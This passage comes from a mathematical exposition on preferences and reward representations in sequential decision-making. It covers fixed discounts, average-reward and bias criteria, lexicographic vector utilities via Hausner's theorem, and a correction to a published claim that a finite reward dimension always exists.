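| Middle path, down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path, down at once and then down again | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

No other fixed discount γ reproduces the walker's preferences either. To match the table, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path must have a reward of 60 − 70γ. The first is larger by 10(1−γ), so staying on the middle path forever gives a higher discounted total than staying on the high path forever, even though the walker prefers the high path.

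Comparisons between options that start on the same path are enough to rule out a fixed discount. Pitis acknowledges that comparing the high path with the middle one is hypothetical, since nobody on the cliff ever chooses between being on one and being on the other. On the middle path, going down after one step is as good as an 87.5% chance of going down at once and a 12.5% chance of never going down. On the high path, the corresponding chances are 50% and 50%. With a fixed discount γ, the chance of going down at once would have to equal γ in both cases. The walker cares less about the future while on the high path, and multipliers of 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.5 for a step along the high path reproduce the utilities exactly. These preferences break none of the seven axioms, though the example doesn't show that people have them.

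A fixed discount can still identify the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis defines the reward as R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility when every later choice is optimal. The resulting process has the right optimal policy and gives it the right value. In the last column of the table, for example, the value for going down at once is correct. The errors affect only inferior policies, so they matter when a decision maker can't find the best policy and has to choose between two worse ones.

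Multipliers above 1 are possible too. Suppose the walker trips half the time when trying to stay on the high path and slides to the middle one, and a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2. Trying to stay high, and going down from the middle path after tripping, has a utility U that satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 (0.5 U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. Staying on the high path forever would have infinite utility, but the chance of that is zero. Epstein's bound on the multiplier relied on repeating the same consumption forever. Pitis argues that a decision maker needn't evaluate sequences that can't occur, just as a chess player needn't evaluate a game that consists of one opening move repeated over and over.

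### Policies that run forever

Horizon continuity excludes many plain sums, including the earlier one in which stopping after any number of waits is worth 1 but waiting forever is worth 0. Bowling and colleagues don't need a utility for endless trajectories, because they compare policies only over the first n steps, for all large n. With rewards, this means preferring a policy if its expected total stays ahead from some step onward. Economists call this the catching-up criterion, which *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) traces to 1965 papers by Atsumi and von Weizsäcker. Abel and Ho describe the rule as a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but not the only one.

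The rule can leave policies unranked even when preferences between lotteries are complete at every horizon. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) gives an example that we can describe as two jobs. The first pays 2 on days 1, 3, 5 and so on. The second pays c on day 1 and then 2 on days 2, 4, 6 and so on. The first job's lead in total pay is 2 − c after an odd number of days and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the job that is ahead changes every day, so neither stays ahead and the rule does not rank them.

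A discount doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the differences between one policy's rewards and another's are 1, −3, 3, −3 and so on. The first policy's lead in total discounted reward is then 1, −½, ¼, −⅛ and so on. The two totals converge to the same value, but neither policy stays ahead.

Jonsson looks for axioms that settle such cases for streams of expected rewards. One is that raising the reward in any period makes a stream better. Another is that adding the same stream to each of two streams doesn't change their ranking. The third, the compensation principle, is that if a stream has a long-run average m, postponing it by one period and receiving m in the meantime is exactly as good as not postponing it. The second job is the first job postponed by a day, with c in the meantime. The first job averages 1 per day, so the jobs are equally good if c = 1, and the first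 is better if c is smaller.

In a finite process, these three axioms are enough to rank all streams that come from stationary policies. If two such streams have different averages, the one with the higher average is better. If they have the same average, let σ be the stream of the first one's leads over the second, and let (0, σ) be σ postponed by one period with 0 in front. In each period, the first stream minus the second equals the change in the lead, which is also σ minus (0, σ). Only differences matter, so the first stream is at least as good as the second exactly when σ is at least as good as (0, σ). By the compensation principle, σ is as good as the same postponed stream with the average lead in front instead of 0. The first stream is therefore at least as good exactly when its average lead is at least 0. For the two jobs, the average lead is 1 − c.

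This ranking, called average overtaking, is hard to extend to all streams. Jonsson cites a result by Lauwers that no explicitly definable ranking compares all sequences of 0s and 1s while rewarding every improvement and treating all periods alike. Jonsson also takes the rewards as given and compares only their expected values, so a guaranteed 2 must be worse than an even chance of 1 or 4. That would be wrong for a risk-averse person if the rewards were money, but rewards derived from a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility already account for the person's attitude to risk.

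### Average reward first, bias second

Bowling and colleagues show that with a plain sum, a policy with a higher long-run average reward always ends up ahead, because its lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If two policies have the same average, the one with the larger bias ends up ahead, because its lead approaches the difference between their biases. A policy's bias is the limit, as n grows, of its expected total reward after n steps minus n times its average.

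These limits don't exist for the two jobs. The first job's total minus the number of days alternates between 1 and 0, and the second's between c − 1 and c. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) covers such cases by defining bias as an average over time when the values don't settle. The biases are then ½ and c − ½, which gives the same ranking as Jonsson's axioms. The rule that prefers whichever job is eventually always ahead still doesn't rank the two if c is between 0 and 2, so it matches comparing average and then bias only when the ordinary limits exist.

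Even bias doesn't capture every difference. A single reward of 1 today and a single reward of 1 tomorrow have the same average and the same bias, and their running totals are equal from tomorrow onwards. Boone and Tuynman describe a sequence of further biases that break such ties. The sequence ends in Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal for all discounts close enough to 1 and therefore favours the reward today.

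Bias counts only when averages are exactly equal, so a tiny change in the rewards can change which policy is best. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two states. Staying in state 1 earns 2 per step, and staying in state 2 earns 2 + θ. Moving from 2 to 1 earns 3, and moving from 1 to 2 earns 0. If θ = 0, it is best to settle in state 1. If θ = 0.001, it is best to settle in state 2, although someone who starts in state 1 needs about 2,000 steps to recover the reward of 2 lost by moving. A learner who sees only noisy rewards can never establish that θ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman construct an algorithm that treats near-ties as ties. Its probability of error shrinks to zero, but in this case it can never certify that its answer is right.

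Comparing averages first and biases second is a lexicographic order, and it violates continuity. Suppose policy A earns 1 at every step, policy B earns 10 at the first step and nothing afterwards, and policy C earns nothing. A is better than B, and B is better than C. Consider a mixture that selects A with probability α at the start and C otherwise. Its expected total after n steps is αn, which exceeds 10 once n is greater than 10/α. The mixture is therefore better than B for every positive α and worse than B if α = 0. No mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so no linear utility with one number per policy can represent this ranking, even though every event has a single scalar reward.

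## How utilities become vectors when continuity fails

The ranking by average and then bias violates continuity for policies that run forever, but preferences over single gambles with a few outcomes can violate it too. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, describes someone who prefers the gamble with the higher expected gain and, if the expected gains are equal, the one with the smaller variance. Suppose the possible outcomes are winning 1, no change and losing 1. A gamble that wins with probability α and loses otherwise has an expected gain of 2α − 1, so this person prefers it to no change if α is above ½ and prefers no change if α is below ½. At α = ½ the expected gains are equal, but the gamble has the larger variance, so the person still prefers no change, and no α makes them indifferent.

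A linear utility can't reproduce this jump. As α rises, the gamble's expected utility changes linearly from the utility of losing to the utility of winning, so it can't pass the utility of no change without equalling it at some α.

The jump can also come at the end of the scale. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) describes a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble on n tosses of a penny. The person is executed if every toss comes up heads and receives $2 otherwise. Someone who would take the $1 for every n violates continuity, because even the smallest chance of execution makes the gamble worse than $1. If $2, $1 and execution have utilities 2, 1 and −1,000,000, this preference fails to hold at 20 tosses. The chance of execution is then 1 in 1,048,576, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.05, which is more than 1. With a larger penalty, it just takes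 more tosses for the gamble to be better than $1. Fishburn mentions the common defence of continuity that people accept small risks of death when they cross a street or drive a car. Whether anyone should refuse all such risks is a separate question from how to represent the preferences of someone who does.

### Lexicographic order

Two numbers per outcome are enough in both examples if we compare them in order of priority. For vectors u and v with d coordinates, u is lexicographically greater than v, written u >lex v, if there is a k such that

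u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ.

Dictionaries order words this way. The vector (1, 0) is greater than (0, 1000) because its first coordinate is larger, and (1, 2) is greater than (1, 0) because the first coordinates are equal and its second is larger.

A linear lexicographic utility u gives each outcome a vector and each lottery the expected value of its outcomes' vectors. It represents preferences if A ≿ B exactly when u(A) is lexicographically greater than or equal to u(B).

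For the person who compares gambles by expected gain and then by variance, a gain of x can have the utility (x, −x²). Variance is the expected square minus the square of the expected gain, so if two gambles have equal expected gains, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller expected square. An even chance of winning or losing 1 has the utility (0, −1), which ranks below (0, 0), the utility of no change. In the penny example, $2, $1 and execution can have the utilities (0, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Any chance of execution makes the first coordinate negative, so no prize can make up for it.

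### Why one real number cannot replace the two

Even a nonlinear function can't always compress two coordinates into one number while preserving a ranking. In the 1954 collection *Decision Processes*, the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which a ranking has a numerical utility. Suppes (1955), reviewing the collection, gave the lexicographic order of the plane as an example of a complete ranking that has none.

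No real-valued function f can reproduce the lexicographic order on all pairs (x, y) with both coordinates between 0 and 1. If f did, then f(x, 1) would be greater than f(x, 0) for each x, because (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0). Each x would therefore have an interval of positive length from f(x, 0) to f(x, 1). If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the interval for x′ would lie entirely above the interval for x. Since the intervals wouldn't overlap and each would contain a fraction, every x would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because fractions can be listed one after another and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

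The gambles over winning 1, no change and losing 1 have the same problem. Gambles with the same expected gain can differ in variance whenever that gain is strictly between −1 and 1, so each such expected gain would need its own interval.

In an example from Fishburn, the numbers from −1 to 1 are ranked by absolute value, with x above −x when x is positive. For each positive x, there must then be an interval between the utilities of −x and x. Fishburn also proves a general condition for a complete and transitive ranking, treating equally good items as one. The ranking has a real-valued utility exactly when there is a countable set of items such that, whenever one item outside the set is better than another item outside it, some item in the set lies strictly between them.

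### Why certain outcomes don't reveal the problem

A set is countable if we can list its members one after another. The courier's finite trajectories are countable because each is made from five kinds of event, so we can list the empty trajectory, then those of length 1, then those of length 2, and so on.

Any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set has a real-valued utility, and Fishburn shows how to construct one. The construction goes through a list of the trajectories and assigns 0 to the first. The mth trajectory gets m if it is better than all the earlier ones, −m if it is worse than all of them, and the same number as an earlier one if the two are equally good. Otherwise, it gets a fraction between the numbers of its nearest neighbours among the earlier trajectories. Such a fraction always exists, so the construction works even if the ranking is lexicographic.

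These numbers rank trajectories correctly when there is no uncertainty, but their expected values may misrank lotteries. In the penny example, 2, 1 and −1,000,000 put $2, $1 and execution in the right order, and the error appeared only when probabilities were involved. For the person who looks at expected gain first, 1, 0 and −1 rank the three guaranteed outcomes correctly but wrongly make an even chance of winning or losing as good as no change. Allowing only fractions as probabilities would make the lotteries countable too, but still no linear utility would fit. We therefore can't tell from a person's ranking of guaranteed trajectories whether their preferences need a vector.

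Even when a utility exists, it may not be a sum of separate terms for each component, which matters because rewards accumulate. Take pairs (a, b) of fractions in lexicographic order. They are countable, so they have a utility, but Fishburn notes that it can't have the form f(a) + g(b). Suppose it did, and let δ be g(1) − g(0), which is positive. If a′ is greater than a, then (a′, 0) is above (a, 1), so f(a′) must exceed f(a) by more than δ. There are infinitely many fractions between 0 and 1, so f would have to rise by more than δ infinitely many times, which is impossible because f(1) − f(0) is finite. If a and b are whole numbers instead, and b is never negative, the sum a + b/(b+1) works.

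If events can vary continuously, the trajectories may be uncountable. For example, someone might rank deliveries by exact duration and break ties by exact cost. No real-valued utility can represent that ranking, even without lotteries.

### Hausner's theorem

In the same 1954 collection, Melvin Hausner dropped continuity from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For finitely many outcomes, he proved that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some linear lexicographic utility represents them. Fishburn points out that Hausner had to assume that mixing preserves indifference as well as strict preference. With continuity, preserving strict preference implies preserving indifference. The independence axiom used so far covers both, because it applies to "at least as good as" in both directions.

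We can prove the theorem by adapting the earlier construction with break-even probabilities. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst, with A ≻ C, and let B be any lottery. By independence, a mixture of A and C gets better as the chance of A rises, so there is a cut-off probability c above which the mixture is better than B and below which it is worse. Continuity would make the mixture at c exactly as good as B, but without it that mixture may be better or worse. Nakamura, building on Fishburn's work, uses these cut-offs as utilities.

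Let u₁(B) be the cut-off for B. To see that u₁ is linear, suppose B and B′ have cut-offs b and b′. For any small ε > 0, B is worse than the mixture with b + ε, and B′ is worse than the mixture with b′ + ε. By independence, an even chance of B or B′ is then worse than the mixture with ½b + ½b′ + ε. By the same reasoning, it is better than the mixture with ½b + ½b′ − ε, so the cut-off for the even chance is the average of b and b′. The same argument works for other odds.

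If one lottery has a higher cut-off than another, it is strictly better, because some mixture of A and C is worse than the first lottery and better than the second. The cut-off can therefore serve as the first coordinate of the utility. In the earlier example, winning, no change and losing have first coordinates of 1, ½ and 0. An even chance of winning or losing also has a first coordinate of ½ but is worse than no change, so the utility needs another coordinate to break the tie.

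The next step uses the fact that a preference between two lotteries depends only on how their probabilities differ. Suppose L − M = k(N − K) for some positive k, where L − M lists the differences between the probabilities in L and M. Then

(L + kK)/(1+k) = (M + kN)/(1+k).

By independence, L ≿ M exactly when (L + kK)/(1+k) ≿ (M + kK)/(1+k). The left-hand lottery equals (M + kN)/(1+k), so this holds exactly when N ≿ K. In the example, moving 0.1 of probability from winning and 0.1 from losing to no change therefore improves every lottery where it is possible.

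We now only need to break ties among lotteries that have the same first coordinate as the uniform lottery, which gives every outcome an equal chance. We find a best and a worst lottery in this set and use cut-offs between them as the second coordinate. If two lotteries elsewhere tie on the first coordinate, the difference between them, once shrunk enough, also occurs between lotteries around the uniform one. The same second coordinate therefore applies to ties everywhere, though some lotteries may tie on both coordinates and need a third.

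In the example, the best such lottery is no change and the worst is an even chance of winning or losing. If we give these two lotteries second coordinates of 1 and 0, the three outcomes can have the following utilities.

| Outcome | Utility from cut-offs | Utility (x, −x²) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| No change | (½, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Losing 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

With n outcomes, we can vary only n − 1 probabilities freely, because all n must add up to 1. Each new coordinate reduces the dimension of the remaining ties by one, so we need at most n − 1 coordinates, or two for three outcomes.

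Conversely, every linear lexicographic utility gives preferences that satisfy the three axioms. Any two vectors are comparable, and the order is transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies the difference between their vectors by a positive number, which doesn't change the position or sign of the first nonzero coordinate.

Each coordinate of the utility vector corresponds to a level of priority. Two strict preferences are on the same level if a large enough chance of satisfying either one can outweigh a small enough chance of violating the other. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the utility more directly by sorting intervals between lotteries into classes that account for the hierarchy.

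### Which transformations preserve the order

A scalar utility is unique up to a positive scale and a shift. For a vector utility, a matrix replaces the scale. The new utility is Au + b, where b is any vector and A is a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries, meaning that all entries above the diagonal are zero. An example is

A = [2 0; −5 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix turns (u₁, u₂) into (2u₁, −5u₁ + 3u₂).

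The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (−5, 3) sends (1, 0) to (2, −5) and (0, 4) to (0, 12). The second coordinates are now further apart, but (2, −5) is still greater because its first coordinate is larger. If two vectors have the same first coordinate, as (1, 0) and (1, 4) do, the term −5u₁ is the same for both. They become (2, −5) and (2, 7), so their difference grows from 4 to 12 and their order stays the same. In general, if two vectors first differ in coordinate k, the entries to the left of the diagonal in row k multiply only coordinates that are equal, so the difference in coordinate k is multiplied by the positive diagonal entry.

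An entry above the diagonal can reverse the order because it lets the second coordinate influence the first. For example, the matrix [1 1; 0 1] leaves (1, 0) unchanged but sends (0, 4), which ranks below (1, 0), to (4, 4), which ranks above it.

The entries below the diagonal make lower coordinates less meaningful than a scalar utility. In the penny example, execution can have the utility (−1, s) for any number s, because s affects two lotteries equally when they have the same chance of execution. When the chances differ, the first coordinate alone determines which lottery is preferred. So s doesn't measure how bad execution is compared with losing a dollar.

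### The smallest dimension, and when it is infinite

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with finitely many coordinates for any set of outcomes, and they treat any two utilities for the same preferences as related by such a matrix and a shift. Both claims need qualification.

Uniqueness requires the smallest possible number of coordinates. One coordinate is enough to rank lotteries over two outcomes with scalar utilities x = 0 and x = 1. With two coordinates, the vectors (x, 0) and (0, x) both rank the lotteries correctly, but no lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal turns the first into the second, because it sends (1, 0) to a vector with a positive first coordinate and so can't produce (0, 1). Adding a shift doesn't help, because (0, 0) must stay where it is.

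If u and v both have the smallest finite number of coordinates, neither u₁ nor v₁ is constant, since we could otherwise remove it. u₁ and v₁ can't rank any two lotteries in opposite ways, and because both are linear, they must be positive multiples of each other up to an added constant. The same argument then applies to the second coordinate among lotteries that tie on the first, and so on. This argument doesn't determine how the second coordinate changes when the first one does, so the entries below the diagonal are free.

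With infinitely many outcomes, a finite number of coordinates may not be enough. Suppose every day is either good or bad, and someone gives each day absolute priority over all later days. Let coordinate k of a trajectory's utility be 1 if day k is good and 0 otherwise. If one coordinate decided preferences about both day 1 and day 2, a large enough chance of a good day 2 would outweigh a small enough chance of a good day 1. That contradicts the priority, so the two days need different coordinates. Trajectories of n days therefore need n coordinates, and since trajectories can have any length, the utility needs infinitely many, even though there are only two kinds of event.

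Nakamura found a condition on preferences that, together with Hausner's axioms, holds exactly when d coordinates are enough. For d = 1, it rules out the jumps that violate continuity. For d = 2, it concerns four lotteries L₁ ≻ L₂ ≻ L₃ ≻ L₄. If every mixture that gives both L₁ and L₃ a positive chance is better than L₂, then some such mixture of L₂ and L₄ must be worse than L₃. The "if" part means the choice between L₂ and L₃ has lower priority than the choice between L₁ and L₂. If the "then" part failed, the choice between L₃ and L₄ would have lower priority still, and a third coordinate would be necessary.

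An infinite hierarchy may have no first coordinate. For example, if someone gives each day absolute priority over all earlier days, no day is the most important. But any two lotteries over finitely many trajectories involve only finitely many days, so the choice depends on the last day on which their chances of a good day differ. The general theorem covers such cases with lexicographic function spaces, which Hausner and Wendel studied in *Ordered vector spaces* (1952). The levels of priority can form any ordered set, but each vector's nonzero coordinates must be arranged so that any two different vectors have a first coordinate in which they differ. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) uses these spaces for discontinuous values.

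### Single numbers that are not real numbers

The proof about the square rules out only real-valued functions. Some larger number systems contain infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, we can write the vector (a, b) as the number a + bε. A difference in a outweighs any real difference in b, so these numbers are ordered the same way as the vectors. The person who compares expected gain first and then variance has the utility x − εx². *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) adapts Hausner and Wendel's proof to this kind of representation, in which powers of a symbol replace coordinates.

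The hyperreal numbers are one such system. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (Molnar, 2017) allows both utilities and probabilities to be infinitesimal or infinite. It starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, and weakens Savage's sixth axiom.

*Surreal Decisions* (2021) keeps a form of continuity by using the surreal numbers, which extend the reals with infinitesimal and infinite quantities. The probability that makes a mixture as good as the middle option may be surreal, and it serves as that option's utility, as in the original construction. For the gamble between winning and losing 1, the expected utility is 2α − 1 − ε, so the gamble is as good as no change when α = ½ + ε/2. The jump at ½ disappears because this probability is above ½ but below every larger real number. Unlike Hausner's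 theorem, which needs only ordinary probabilities, this form of continuity requires people to have preferences about infinitesimal chances, which no coin or die can provide.

Some theories that use infinitesimals are not lexicographic. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* weakens independence as well as continuity, whereas a lexicographic utility satisfies independence in full. When a + bε does represent a lexicographic vector, calculating with it still requires keeping track of two real numbers, a and b.

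## The general form of vector rewards under memorylessness

Hausner's theorem gives every trajectory a utility vector, but it leaves open how to build that vector from single events. Memorylessness supplies this step, as it did for scalar utilities. The theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues is that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness if and only if there are a finite number d, a reward vector r(e) with d coordinates for each event e, and a d × d matrix Γ(e) for each event such that the rule

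u(empty) = 0 and u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

defines a linear lexicographic utility for those preferences. For a terminal event, Γ(e) is the zero matrix. For every other event, it is lower-triangular with positive diagonal entries, like the matrices that preserve lexicographic order. If d = 1, this is the scalar rule with a reward and a multiplier.

The claim that a finite d always exists is false, but the rest of the theorem holds whenever finitely many coordinates are enough.

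### The proof

Let d be the smallest number of coordinates that suffices. Take a lexicographic utility u with d coordinates, shifted so that u(empty) = 0. For a fixed event e, define v(L) = u(e·L).

If e is not terminal, memorylessness makes v a second linear lexicographic utility for the same preferences. Since u and v both have the smallest possible number of coordinates, they can differ only by a lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal and a shift:

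u(e·L) = r + Γ u(L).

The matrix is Γ(e) and the shift is r(e), which is again the utility of the event on its own. If e is terminal, v is constant, so Γ(e) = 0 and u(e·L) = r(e) for every L.

Shakerinava and colleagues start from any finite-dimensional utility, although uniqueness can fail when there are superfluous coordinates. Choosing the smallest d closes this gap.

Conversely, suppose the rule holds. Completeness, transitivity and independence follow from the lexicographic utility. For memorylessness, compare two lotteries L and M after e. The reward cancels, which leaves

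u(e·L) − u(e·M) = Γ(e) [u(L) − u(M)].

If Γ(e) is lower-triangular with a positive diagonal, it preserves lexicographic order, so e·L ≿ e·M exactly when L ≿ M. If Γ(e) = 0, the difference in utility between e·L and e·M is zero, so all continuations after e are equally good.

### What each entry of the matrix does

Suppose a courier cares first about delivering urgent medicines and second about pay. Let an event e have

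r(e) = (1, 3) and Γ(e) = [0.5 0; 2 0.8].

If the continuation has utility (4, −1), the first coordinate of the total is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the second is 3 + 2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 10.2. The table compares this continuation with two worse ones.

| Utility of the continuation | Utility with e in front |
|---|---|
| (4, −1) | (3, 10.2) |
| (4, −2) | (3, 9.4) |
| (3, 100) | (2.5, 89) |

The order is the same in both columns. The first two continuations tie on medicines and differ by 1 in pay, and e shrinks this difference to 0.8. The third has far more pay but still ranks last because it scores lower on medicines, which matter more than pay.

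The diagonal entries scale the priority levels separately. Here after e, later medicines count half as much and later pay counts 80% as much. As with scalar multipliers, either entry could exceed 1.

The 2 below the diagonal lets a higher priority feed into a lower one. For a case where this is the only effect, suppose the courier can sign a contract that pays a bonus of 50 for each later delivery. Signing has a reward of (0, 0) and the matrix [1 0; 50 1]. A delivery has a reward of (1, 0) and the identity matrix, which leaves everything after it unchanged. Then

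u(sign, deliver) = (1, 50) and u(deliver, sign) = (1, 0).

The courier prefers to sign first, but would never give up even a small chance of a delivery for the bonus.

An entry above the diagonal would let pay influence the first coordinate. If we replaced the 0 in Γ(e) with 0.1, the first coordinate after e would be 2.9 for the continuation (4, −1) and 12.5 for (3, 100), so e would reverse the courier's preference. A smaller positive entry would also cause a reversal, for some lottery that offers a tiny chance of an additional delivery and an almost certain loss of pay. If the chance is small enough, the courier would accept the lottery before e but refuse it afterwards.

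A zero on the diagonal would also violate memorylessness, unless the whole matrix is zero. Suppose the courier inherits a fortune and stops caring about pay but still cares about medicines. Two continuations with the same deliveries and different pay were not equally good before the inheritance, but are equally good after it. Under memorylessness, an event can cancel all preferences about what follows or none of them, but not only those at one priority level.

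When several events precede a continuation, we multiply their matrices in the order in which the events happen. With scalar multipliers, that order doesn't affect the weight of later events, but with matrices it can. Suppose the courier may move to a town where pay is worth half as much, which has the matrix [1 0; 0 0.5]. The products are

sign, then move: [1 0; 50 0.5]
move, then sign: [1 0; 25 0.5]

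A contract signed before the move keeps its full bonus of 50 per delivery, while one signed afterwards adds only 25. The courier must therefore remember three numbers from the past, instead of one, to value what comes next. With d levels, the courier must remember d(d+1)/2 numbers.

### Single discounts and diagonal matrices

Temporal γ-indifference removes most of this freedom, because it requires certain pairs of mixtures to be equally good. Under a lexicographic utility, two lotteries are equally good only if their vectors agree in every coordinate. One indifference therefore gives d equations, and the scalar proof applies to each of them. If γ is the same for all events, the result is

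u(e·τ) = r(e) + γ u(τ).

This is the discounted version of the theorem. The matrix has γ everywhere on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so all priority levels have the same discount and no level contributes to another. If γ may vary between events, as Bowling and colleagues allow, each event has its own γ(e), which applies to every level.

Someone who discounts medicines by 0.99 per step and pay by 0.9 has memoryless preferences but violates temporal γ-indifference. Work on lexicographic reinforcement learning had already allowed for such preferences. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops algorithms that take several rewards in order of priority, each with its own fixed discount between 0 and 1. In terms of the theorem, every event has the same diagonal matrix. Because this matrix is diagonal, the algorithms update their estimate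 for each reward using that reward and its discount. Higher priorities affect this update only by restricting which actions the algorithms consider.

Diagonal matrices are less restrictive than they look, because a change of coordinates can sometimes remove an entry below the diagonal. With two levels, we can replace u₂ with u₂ + s u₁ for any number s without changing the ranking of lotteries. If an event has the matrix [a 0; c b], the diagonal entries stay the same and c becomes

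c − s (b − a).

For the event in the table, a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 2, so choosing s = 20/3 makes c zero. This change of coordinates turns the reward into (1, 29/3) and the continuation (4, −1) into (4, 77/3). The total is then (3, 30.2), which matches the result of applying the same change to the original total, (3, 10.2).

Diagonal matrices suffice for two levels exactly when a single s satisfies c = s (b − a) for every nonterminal event. The bonus contract alone rules this out, because it has a = b = 1 and c = 50, so s (b − a) is 0 for every s. A diagonal representation would have to assign the identity matrix to both signing and delivering. Their rewards would then add up, and the courier would be indifferent about which came first.

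### One repeatable event can need infinitely many levels

Suppose there is only one kind of event, e, and it can happen any number of times. A run of n events is written eⁿ, and e⁰ is the empty trajectory. To compare two lotteries over finitely many runs, an agent finds the longest run to which they give different probabilities and prefers the lottery that gives it the higher probability. The agent then prefers a one-in-a-million chance of e², and e⁰ otherwise, to e for certain. The same holds for e³ against e², and so on.

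These preferences satisfy all four axioms of the theorem:

- Completeness holds because any two different lotteries have a longest run on which they differ.
- For transitivity, suppose L ≻ M and M ≻ N. On the longest run where the three probabilities aren't all equal, L's is at least M's and M's is at least N's, with at least one strict inequality. So L ≻ N.
- Mixing two lotteries with a third multiplies all the differences between their probabilities by the same positive number, so independence holds.
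- Putting e in front makes every run one event longer. The run that decides the comparison changes from eⁿ to eⁿ⁺¹, but its probabilities stay the same, so memorylessness holds as well.

Yet no finite vector can represent them. Suppose one could, and let k(n) be the first coordinate in which eⁿ⁻¹ and eⁿ differ. Any positive chance of eⁿ⁺¹, with eⁿ⁻¹ otherwise, is better than eⁿ for certain. If the gain from eⁿ to eⁿ⁺¹ first appeared in coordinate k(n) or a later one, a small enough chance of it could not make up for the risk of getting eⁿ⁻¹ instead of eⁿ. So k(n+1) must be smaller than k(n). The sequence k(1), k(2), … would then have to decrease forever, which is impossible because no coordinate comes before the first. The same argument rules out an infinite list of coordinates numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

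A utility with infinitely many coordinates does exist, but it has no first coordinate, because every level has another above it. Let coordinate n be the probability of at least n events, and give larger n priority over smaller n. Putting e in front of τ moves every number up one level and puts a 1 in the lowest. We can still write this as r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ), but Γ(e) now shifts the priority levels, whereas a triangular matrix would scale them. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves a uniqueness theorem that allows for this. Under that theorem, two representations can differ by positive scales, by contributions from higher levels to lower ones, and by any matching of their levels that preserves order. If both have the same finite number of levels, the only such matching pairs first with first, second with second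 and so on, which is why the finite theorem has triangular matrices.

The number system in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* offers a shorter description, since it contains infinite numbers as well as infinitesimals. If ω is infinite, we can give eⁿ the utility ω + ω² + … + ωⁿ. This follows the scalar rule

u(e·τ) = ω + ω u(τ),

so the event has both a reward and a multiplier of ω.

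### The assumption that repairs the theorem

The mistake comes from applying Hausner's result for finitely many outcomes to trajectories, when even a single repeatable event produces infinitely many of them. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) had noted that infinite outcome sets may need an additional axiom to limit the number of lexicographic levels.

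In their preprint, Shakerinava and colleagues do not assume such an axiom but still state that a finite d exists. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, they describe Hausner's vectors as having "arbitrary dimension" and promise "the general d-dimensional case". This wording is accurate if we assume from the start that d coordinates are enough, but the abstract contains no condition that would guarantee this.

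The missing assumption is that preferences have only finitely many levels of priority. Nakamura (2000), in *Finite-dimensional utilities*, expressed it as a condition on preferences, which Nakamura simplified later that year. For at most d levels, the simpler condition extends the one for two levels from four lotteries to d + 2:

L₁ ≻ L₂ ≻ … ≻ L_(d+2).

Suppose that for every k from 1 to d − 1, all mixtures that give both L_k and L_(k+2) a positive chance are better than L_(k+1). The condition then requires some mixture of L_d and L_(d+2) to be worse than L_(d+1). The runs eᵈ⁺¹, eᵈ, …, e, e⁰ violate this condition for every d, because any chance of a longer run is better than getting the next shorter one for certain. If we add the condition for some d, the sequential theorem holds with at most d coordinates.

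Limiting the length of trajectories doesn't have the same effect, because the matrix can lose the form in the theorem even when the number of coordinates is finite. If e can happen at most twice, two coordinates are enough, with utilities of (0, 0) for the empty trajectory, (0, 1) for e and (1, 1) for e². Since r(e) = (0, 1), the rule requires Γ(e) to turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), so Γ(e) must have a nonzero entry above the diagonal. This entry reverses no preference, because e can only precede the empty trajectory or another e, and lotteries over these two never differ in the first coordinate.

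The discounted version needs a weaker assumption. Under temporal γ-indifference, the utility of any trajectory is a weighted sum of the reward vectors of its events. With m kinds of event, all utilities lie in a space of at most m dimensions, so m coordinates are enough. The courier with five kinds of event never needs more than five levels, however long the trajectories are. With one kind of event, one coordinate is enough, because e² is worth 1 + γ times as much as e and so can't be infinitely better. An infinite hierarchy can arise only if there are infinitely many kinds of event, for example if each kind takes absolute priority over the one before it.

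## The two-dimensional reward for a single infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem does not specify the number of priority levels, and the sequential version requires that number to be finite. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that there are exactly two levels when one outcome is so bad that nothing can justify even the smallest chance of it and when preferences among lotteries that avoid this outcome satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

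### The Safety First axiom

Write † for the bad outcome, which for the courier might be a fatal accident. Every outcome exactly as bad as † counts as a catastrophe, and every other outcome counts as safe. Safety First requires that
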